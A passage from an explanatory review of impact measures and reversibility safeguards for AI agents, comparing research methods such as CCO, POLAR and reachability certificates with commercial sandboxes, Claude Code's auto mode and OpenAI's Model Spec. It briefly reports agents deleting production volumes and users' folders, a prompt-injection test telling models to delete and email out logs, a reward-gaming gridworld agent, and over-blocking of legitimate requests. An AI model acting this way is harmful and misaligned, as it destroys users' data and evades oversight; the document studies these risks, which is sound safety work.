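| CCO, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

With a 10% target, CCO roughly halved violations in the first game and lost 5 points of reward, a small loss compared with the variation between runs. In the second game, it cut violations by almost three quarters but lost about a quarter of the reward. In a separate coding test, the rate of bad outcomes again stayed near its target, but with a 10% target the agent solved 15.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without a penalty.

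The games were a favourable setting because the program counted the violations of every action before the agent moved. It needed these counts to find the baseline, and they also identified the least harmful actions. A simpler rule could have picked the most useful of those actions and avoided every excess violation that the counter could detect, but the test didn't compare CCO with such a rule. CCO should be more valuable when nobody can tell whether an action was harmful until afterwards.

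Only one of the experiments kept AUP's attainable values, and it used a gridworld instead of a language model. The agent crosses a grid inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. CCO and fixed-weight AUP did harm on about the same share of steps (22.9% and 22.5%), but CCO earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP. In a winter comparison, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the CCO agent visited 36. The CCO agent also did more harm that winter, because it had become less cautious when the risk fell.

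### What the scores leave out

AUP's attainable values measure what the agent could still do after an action, while a score records only an evaluator's judgment of the action. None of the five evaluators in the text games rated whether the player could go back or which choices would remain. An evaluator could be instructed to consider these things, but the quality of the measure would then depend on what the evaluator knows. An evaluator that doesn't know a folder has no backup may give deleting the folder the same score as leaving it alone.

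In that case the penalty is zero and no weight can stop the deletion. The proof rules this out by assuming that every action other than the baseline has some penalty. A small difference in scores is enough for the proof, but the large weight it may require can make the agent useless. Overman and Bayati show that the weight needed to block all harmful actions is at most B/κ, where B is the largest advantage in utility over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. With B = 0.7 and κ = 0.1, this bound is 7. The harmless action A in the example loses to the baseline at a weight of 0.4, so as the weight increased, the agent would give up A long before it was sure to avoid the harmful action.

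Taking the absolute difference also makes less sense for scores than for abilities. A gain in ability can be dangerous, but in the text games a higher score meant more ethical conduct. An action that the evaluators rated 3 points better than the baseline received the same penalty as one they rated 3 points worse.

Scores have an advantage over attainable values because evaluators can flag harm that leaves the agent's own abilities intact. For example, an evaluator that reads a proposed email could detect that it sends a confidential document to the wrong person, whereas AUP may miss this error. However, the measure then depends on human values.

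### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the baseline is harmless. In the text games this was true by definition, because the loss counted only violations beyond the baseline's. But stopping partway through a job, such as moving a database, can do damage. Suppose the baseline is to stop, stopping causes a bad outcome 20% of the time, and the target is 10%. Once the weight is high enough that the agent always stops, the weight keeps rising by an average of 0.01 per step, and the agent keeps stopping despite the damage this does.

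The program also has to observe the losses. Late reports are manageable. If they arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/(t + 1), so a 50-step delay would raise the limit in the example from 10.5% to 15.5% after 1,000 steps. Random errors that average to zero also do little harm in the long run. Bad outcomes that nobody notices are more serious, because the program counts them as good and lowers the weight. If people notice only half of the bad outcomes, a 10% target can allow a true rate of 20%.

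Finally, the guarantee limits the average loss, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Each loss is capped at 1, so deleting a production database may count no more than sending a rude email. The weight also rises only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the loss is permanent.

### Searching for a way to undo a tool call

Before an agent makes a tool call, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the call can be undone. It uses an ontology, a machine-readable description of a set of tools, in which a person has recorded how each tool's effects can be reversed. Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how confident that person is. The ontology has five kinds of entry, and the examples come from an airline's booking system.

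| Kind of effect | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | None in the airline system | w |
| Reversible if a condition holds | Changing the baggage on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensable at a loss | Changing flights and paying the price difference | w · (1 − loss) |
| Uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| Reaches someone outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

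When the agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR works through these steps:

1. It rebuilds a record of the current state from the database and the calls the agent has already made.
2. It searches the ontology for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one.
3. It scores each step of that sequence and takes the lowest score.
4. If it finds no sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the call and the agent gives a refusal instead.

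Suppose the person who wrote the entry for changing flights gave it a weight of 0.95. If changing back loses 10% of the value, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and POLAR allows the call. If it loses 20%, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the call. Transferring a customer to a human agent scores 0 because it can't be undone, although CCO could use the same step as its cautious baseline.

POLAR isn't an impact measure in the usual sense, because it has no penalty weight or inaction baseline. It's closer to the undo planning that Daum and colleagues developed for cloud systems. Kang and colleagues also cite *Leave no Trace* and the method that learns reversibility from the order of events. POLAR doesn't test its undo sequences or fully simulate the state after the call, so a sequence that looks complete in the ontology could still fail.

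The POLAR evaluation used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and six models, most of them small. It included 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, kind of task and safeguard. The main comparison was with a critic, adapted from an earlier system called InferAct, that uses GPT-4o-mini to judge each proposed change. The table shows task rewards averaged over the six models.

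| Tasks | No safeguard | Critic | POLAR | Models that did better with POLAR than with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 6 of 6 |
| Retail | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1 of 6 |
| Telecom | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1 of 6 |

POLAR beat the critic in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and in 8 it beat having no safeguard. On airline tasks, it raised the reward of the four weakest models by 0.11 to 0.18 but lowered the reward of the two strongest by 0.07 and 0.12. It may not help the much more capable models now in use.

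Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, which the airline system lacks, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so almost any safeguard that stops it from acting could raise its score.

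The retail results show a problem with strict bans. POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, but the customer may well have asked for them. A weighted penalty, like the one that lets a cooking robot break eggs, could allow such a call when the task is valuable enough. Nobody labelled which of the 1,745 blocked calls were harmful, so the tests don't show how much damage POLAR prevented.

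### Calculating the chance of reaching harm

Krakovna and colleagues use reachability to measure which good states an agent can no longer reach. Two other projects instead use it to estimate how likely the agent is to reach a state that the designer has marked as unsafe.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, shrink the agent's world to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it can write files and whether the user has confirmed a change. This turns an unmanageable number of states into a small MDP. They then estimate from logs what each kind of tool call leads to, and calculate the worst risk of harm within k steps:

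V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over plausible probabilities q, of Σ_s′ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

V is always 1 in unsafe states. "Plausible" means close enough to the logged frequencies, and the margin shrinks as the logs grow. Suppose a kind of call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the model has 20 uncertain combinations of state and action. If the call never did harm in 100 logged uses, the calculation at 95% confidence still allows a harm rate of up to 18%. After 4,000 harmless uses, it allows up to about 3%. The program removes risky actions from the permitted list until the total risk is below the designer's limit. The result holds for any model that keeps to the list, so a company can change models without repeating the calculation.

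In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei built the list of forbidden combinations of state and action from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did harm. A version that used the logged frequencies directly forbade nothing and calculated a risk of zero, yet an adversary could cause harm every time. The cautious version forbade 4.2% of the combinations and stopped the adversary completely. They also tested small Qwen2.5 models, and some runs included hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. The filter reduced unsafe outcomes from as many as 84.7% of runs to none in 1,050 runs. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the filter.

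This approach can prevent a first mistake, but only if the engineer already knows what to look for. The engineer has to choose the facts, list every possible outcome and mark the unsafe states. A list of facts that omitted whether the test and live systems share a volume would not have protected against the PocketOS deletion. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about user confirmation, a statistical check on the logs detected the omission, but they warn that passing the check doesn't prove the list is complete.

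Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail to predict how close an agent will come to failure even if it behaves as safely as possible from now on:

V(z) = max over policies of min over time of m(sₜ)

Here z is the agent's internal summary of its situation, and m is the distance from failure, which is negative once failure has happened. Suppose a shopping assistant must keep a user's balance above $1,000. The balance is $1,800 and rent of $700 is due next week, so the margin will fall to $100 and V is 100. If the assistant spends $300, the balance is still $1,500, but V drops to −200 because the rent will push the account below the limit, so the guardrail would block the purchase.

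Besides detecting danger, the guardrail learns a recovery policy that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one. This matters when refusing to act is dangerous, as in the driving example where the inaction baselines fail. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the guardrail predicted failures more accurately than guardrails that evaluate only the agent's text, without reducing task performance. A designer must still define failure in advance, which an impact measure is meant to make unnecessary.

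### Penalties and options for other people

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) comes closer to the original idea of a side-effect penalty. Its language-model agents can do favours for another team that damage an absent team's work. When the agents received a penalty for harming the absent team, the share of risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of requests they granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers had already identified the kind of harm to penalise, so the experiment doesn't test whether a general impact measure would have found it. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier favours seemed to help agents choose safer ways to grant requests instead of refusing them.

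Work on people's options has also been applied to language models, but only partly. Heitzig and Potham compare their objective to impact measures because both preserve options, but their results are for planning agents with an explicit model of the world. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* trains language models but estimates people's options only indirectly. Song and colleagues' EELMA measures an agent's influence but doesn't restrain it.

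Many more papers cite the older measures than use them. Waghmare and Sufi, for example, cite relative reachability but assign their reversibility classes without calculating it. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for how well agents recover from errors, lists the relative reachability paper among its references. Kovalenko and Redchych, who built EffectWorld, cite the same paper and observe that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished agents.

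## Where did the safeguards in deployed agents come from?

A researcher who cites relative reachability has at least come across it. Companies that sell agents seldom list their influences, so a missing citation doesn't show that their engineers had never read the research. To judge whether a safeguard owes anything to the theory of 2012 to 2021, we can apply four tests:

1. Does its documentation cite the theory?
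2. Does it use the theory's vocabulary?
3. Does it use a mechanism from the theory, such as a baseline, a penalty or a measure of reachability?
4. Did any of the theory's authors build it, or work at the company that did?

AUP clearly influenced CCO. Overman and Bayati cite AUP, describe their method in its terms and keep most of its formula. The evidence of influence is usually weaker for commercial safeguards. A shared term may come from another field, two groups may invent the same mechanism independently, and a researcher who joins a company may never work on the product that has the safeguard.

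### Precedents in software engineering

Programmers were limiting and reversing the damage from faulty programs decades before anyone proposed an impact measure. Many safeguards for agents have a close precedent in that work.

| Older idea | How it limits damage | Example in today's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Either all of a group of changes take effect or none do | Rolling back a database change before it is committed |
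| Saga | Each step has a second action that makes up for it | Cancelling a booking for a fee |
| Idempotency | Repeating a request has no further effect | A bank that ignores a second payment with the same reference number |
| Version control | Old versions stay available | Restoring a committed file that an agent deleted |
| Least privilege | A program gets only the access it needs | An access token limited to one project |
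| Operating-system sandbox | The system blocks actions outside a permitted area | The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code |
| Effect system | Labels describe what a piece of code may do | Tool hints in the Model Context Protocol |

A transaction works well for short jobs. If a program is moving $100 between two accounts and crashes halfway, the database cancels the withdrawal. But the database usually has to block other programs from the affected records until the transaction ends, so a job that takes hours would keep those programs waiting.

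Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas for such jobs in 1987. A saga splits the job into steps T₁, T₂ and so on, each a short transaction, and pairs each step with a compensating action C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step j, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

For example, a program that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. Other people can see the bookings in the meantime, so the hotel may already have turned another guest away.

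Zhai and colleagues write that their four classes of action mirror the saga pattern. They apply these classes to cases where users change their minds while an agent is working. If the new request conflicts with something the agent has already done, what the agent can do about it depends on the class of that action. Reading a file needs no undoing, and an action with an exact inverse usually takes little work to undo. Compensable actions require extra work that no planner can avoid, and irreversible ones prevent the agent from fully satisfying the new request.

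Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything since, and plans again. Suppose an agent organising a party has read the guests' calendars, written a guest list, booked a hall and ordered a cake, and the user then asks for a different hall. The agent keeps the guest list and cancels the hall. It also cancels the cake because it ordered it after booking the hall, even though the cake would have suited either hall. As printed, the algorithm undoes the first step first, whereas a saga starts with the last. The order matters if an agent has created a folder and then put a file in it, since many systems won't delete a folder that isn't empty.

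In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this method produced results about as good as starting over and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps. The simulated tools came with reversibility labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could work out the labels itself.

Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio ρ, the share of its available tools that either change nothing or can be undone exactly. They conclude that, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n of the actions in a run of n steps will have an unavoidable cost if the user changes the request, but this follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 364 of the 536 tools are in the two safest classes, so ρ is about 0.68 and, by that formula, at least about 32 of every 100 calls would have such a cost. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls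 appeared irreversible. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's leaves out actions that can be compensated for, but the size of the gap suggests that agents mostly use the safer tools.

*Revisable by Design* recommends changing the tools. Developers can add ways to compensate for an action, make actions reversible by default, or reorder a job so that irreversible steps come late. Railway made deletions through its API reversible by default when it extended its 48-hour delay to them.

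### Labels and sandboxes

Effect systems are a precedent for labelling the tools agents use. In 1988, Lucassen and Gifford described a programming language whose compiler works out what kind of value each piece of code returns and what the code may do to memory, such as read or write it. The compiler can then tell which pieces can safely run at the same time.

The Model Context Protocol has similar labels for tools. A "read-only" tool doesn't change its environment. A "destructive" tool may delete or overwrite things, whereas a non-destructive one only adds to them. An "idempotent" tool has no further effect if the agent calls it again with the same inputs. By default, a tool without labels counts as possibly destructive.

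None of these hints means "reversible". Deleting a file is normally destructive but also idempotent, since a second attempt finds nothing left to delete. Idempotency makes an action safe to retry but doesn't help undo it. Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that leave the world unchanged, which would be "read-only" in the protocol's terms.

A compiler checks effect labels against the code, but nobody has to check a tool's hints. Under the protocol, programs must not trust hints from a server they don't trust. The lack of a required check is one reason the hints can disagree with a registry such as Waghmare and Sufi's.

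In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program should have only the access it needs for its job. Codex's sandbox applies this principle through the operating system, which limits which files the agent's commands can change and how they can access the network. These limits don't rely on labels, and they hold whatever commands the model issues. The home folders that GPT-5.6 deleted were mostly on computers where users had given the agent full access.

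Anthropic says in an engineering post that its engineers have put the most effort into this kind of containment, which includes sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing network traffic. The company adds that many of its most surprising security failures also occurred in this area.

### From permission prompts to a classifier

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default permissions originally required the agent to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. This was safe in principle, but users couldn't start a long task and leave it running unattended.

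Asking users for approval also led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's usage data, users accepted about 93% of requests. This doesn't by itself show that they were approving dangerous actions, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who expects to approve a request is less likely to notice if it is dangerous.

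Users who wanted fewer permission prompts could either configure a sandbox, which takes work each time the agent needs a new ability, or turn off permission checks altogether. Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the classifier's targets as actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". Auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, but Enterprise customers still have to opt in.

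Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, two of which are destructive. If it asks for approval every time and a tired user notices only one of the two, the user has answered 200 prompts and one destructive call still gets through. A classifier that caught 90% of destructive calls and wrongly stopped 2% of the others would stop about six calls and let through 0.2 destructive calls on average. A classifier that caught only 40% would let through 1.2 on average, more than the tired user did. Anthropic acknowledges that any defence based on probabilities will miss some cases.

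Auto mode closely resembles the filter that Grinsztajn and colleagues tested on Cartpole in 2021. That filter rejected any action that looked irreversible, and the agent had to choose again. Anthropic reports that when auto mode blocks a call, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The similarity could be a coincidence, because Anthropic explains auto mode as a response to approval fatigue, and anyone trying to reduce approval prompts would probably think of asking only about actions that are hard to undo.

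### Side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

The vocabulary of safety research is easiest to find in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, which it uses to train and evaluate them. The October 2025 version has a section called "Control and communicate side effects", which instructs the model to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to keep each action in proportion to the task.

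According to the section, the model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and actions it can reverse itself over those the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a dry run, in case the plan fails or someone stops it halfway. In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to show the user the list of newsletters first and offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

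These instructions fit the theory well, but "side effect" has two meanings. Amodei and colleagues use it for a change that the task didn't require, while programmers use it for anything a function does besides return a value, even if that is the function's whole purpose. OpenAI lists buying a ticket and sending an email as side effects, and notes that even generating text may technically consume the user's time and money. If a user asks an agent to buy a ticket, the purchase is a side effect only in the programmer's sense. But OpenAI also warns against "additional external impacts" in the same section, which is much closer to the safety researchers' sense, so the wording seems to draw on both.

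A neighbouring section has a clearer origin. Under it, the model and the user must agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must ask the user. Every scope needs a time limit, and any other agents that help with the task must stay within it. For a business trip to London, the model might propose a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. OpenAI compares this approach to least privilege and to capability-based security, in which a program can use a resource only if it holds a specific permission for it.

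Under the 2025 Spec, the model should default to inaction when two of the highest-level rules conflict. This could be harmful if the agent is halfway through a job, a weakness that some impact measures share.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the guidance on side effects a decision rubric, a set of considerations that the model should balance against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly. A penalty weight λ would make the same trade-off with a number, but OpenAI does not give the model a formula. OpenAI also says that the Spec describes the behaviour it wants, without every detail of how it produces that behaviour. Training could in principle include an impact penalty, although OpenAI has not published one.

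The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's list of changes, which describes the control of side effects as a "user-level" principle. In the October 2025 version it was a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers could override. A user can now override it with an explicit instruction, which is a little like letting the user set the weight of an impact penalty to zero.

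Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. A related rule, which remains at the root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Without this rule, an agent that mistook a live database for a simulation might delete it.

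Written policies can change what agents do. In the simulated workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions only when it ran without OpenAI's rules about when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that asking about trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically, the same problem that led Anthropic to build auto mode.

Anthropic wrote its general guidance, *Claude's constitution*, mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for human readers. The constitution uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. Relying on character is very different from using an impact measure, since a considerate person leaves a colleague's files alone without calculating how many states would become unreachable.

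### Applying the four tests

The table includes two research systems for comparison, CCO and Zhai and colleagues' algorithm. "None known" is a weaker claim than "no", because product documentation seldom includes references.

| Safeguard | Cites the theory | Uses its vocabulary | Uses its mechanism | Link to its authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCO (research) | Yes | Yes | Most of AUP's penalty | No |
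| Zhai and colleagues' algorithm (research) | No; cites sagas | Partly | No; uses compensation | No |
| Model Spec on side effects (2025) | No | Yes, mixed with programmers' usage | Similar priorities, no formula | Same company |
| Model Spec on scope (2025) | No; names least privilege | Partly | No; limits authority | Same company |
| Claude Code's auto mode | None known | "Irreversible" | Resembles a reversibility filter | Same company |
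| Sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code | None known | No | No; restrict access | Same company |
| Tool hints | None known | Mostly programmers' terms | No; labels only | Same company |

The first three columns separate documented influence from resemblance. Impact measures have a documented influence only on CCO, which is not part of a commercial product. The side-effects section and auto mode resemble the theory, while the other commercial safeguards look much more like ordinary software engineering.

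*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, which introduced the Model Context Protocol. A third, John Schulman, had already co-founded OpenAI and stayed there until 2024, the year it published the first Model Spec. A fourth, Paul Christiano, led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. Jan Leike, the first author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic.

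So people who knew the side-effects problem well held senior positions at both companies, but this doesn't show who wrote any particular safeguard. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed text to the Spec and that anyone at the company can propose changes. The link to the two companies is also stronger for the researchers who posed the problem than for those who, like Krakovna at DeepMind, tried to solve it with a formula.

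### How much credit does the theory deserve?

The case for the theory is that access controls don't guide an agent's choice among the actions they permit. Suppose an agent has permission to archive old emails and to delete them. Least privilege allows both, and a saga could at best compensate for the damage after a deletion. Neither gives the agent a reason to archive the emails rather than delete them. An impact measure does, and so does OpenAI's instruction to prefer reversible actions. A language-model agent needs this kind of guidance because it chooses its own means, whereas the programmer of a conventional database job has already decided which records it will delete.

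The same argument applies to power. The 2025 Spec prohibits the model from pursuing self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating credentials and computing resources for their own sake. Turner and colleagues addressed the same behaviour in their off-switch level and later theorems, but the designers of transactions were not concerned with it. OpenAI also describes much of the writing of the Spec as "translation" of existing work on behaviour, safety and policy. It doesn't name that work, but research by its current and former staff would be an obvious place to look.

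The opposing argument is that engineers would have built these safeguards anyway. Careful system administrators made backups, did dry runs and archived files long before 2016. By 2013, Weber and colleagues had a program that warned people before an irreversible cloud operation. Companies also had strong practical reasons to act. OpenAI lists new capabilities and products among the usual causes of changes to the Spec, and gives the rules for autonomous agents as an example. It was also responding to a problem it had observed when it trained Codex models to leave users' edits alone.

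The commercial safeguards also aren't known to compute a baseline, a set of attainable goals or a penalty for lost options, which are the distinctive features of impact measures. Sandboxes, tool hints and permission prompts would probably look the same today if nobody had published relative reachability or AUP.

Most of the safeguards in the table therefore more likely came from engineering practice than from the theory. The theory is a more plausible source for the general instruction that an agent should choose the less disruptive of two permitted actions and avoid gathering power along the way. But the designers could have based that instruction on their idea of a good employee. The 2025 Spec compares the model to a conscientious employee when it discusses pushing back on bad requests. Early drafts, or interviews with the people who wrote the side-effects section, could settle the question.

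### Why the formulas did not follow

If the theory did supply the problem, we still need to explain why companies didn't adopt its solutions. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Krakovna discussed several obstacles to applying impact measures. The interview predates the sale of language-model agents, so it can't be an account of why interest in impact measures declined.

Krakovna described research on side effects as a minimal form of value alignment. Specifying everything people want is difficult, but specifying that an agent should have a low impact might be easier. A low-impact agent could avoid catastrophes such as turning the planet into paperclips, even if nobody had described human values correctly. By 2021, however, Krakovna had largely come to agree with the researcher Rohin Shah that an impact measure can't be both independent of human values and useful.

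If designers have to learn what people value anyway, a separate penalty may be unnecessary, because they could teach the agent those values directly. Krakovna was unsure how to answer this objection, but thought a reward with a distinct low-impact term might be easier for people to interpret than a single learned reward that mixed everything together.

Another obstacle is that "doing nothing" has no clear meaning outside a toy environment. Krakovna had also changed her mind about which form of inaction to use. She had rejected the stepwise baseline because of the open front door example, but had no satisfactory replacement.

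One possible remedy was for the task reward to specify what to achieve and the impact measure to specify what to avoid. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the good effects of an achievement can be impossible to list. If an AI invents a cure for cancer, people will live longer and do countless things they otherwise wouldn't have. A designer would have to mark all of these as wanted, while still counting the pollution from a new power station as unwanted. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult. Marking the effects would also require much of the work that an impact measure was supposed to save.

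Even the toy environments had to be designed carefully. In the first version of the conveyor-belt level, the agent learned to take the vase off the belt and put it back repeatedly, collecting the reward each time. Krakovna changed the level so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back, and described the fix as a bit of a hack.

Language models probably made these obstacles less pressing, because a designer can now describe low impact in words. Training on millions of documents gives a model some information about what matters more, such as wedding photographs over old logs or a customer's database over a temporary folder, so it doesn't need a weight for every state. Current safeguards rely on this training whenever they include an instruction to avoid side effects without defining them.

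But relying on the model's judgement gives up the independence Turner wanted from an impact measure, which was meant to work even when the agent was wrong about what matters. The PocketOS agent guessed that deleting a volume would affect only the test system, and the effect of a written instruction to avoid side effects would have depended on the same guess.
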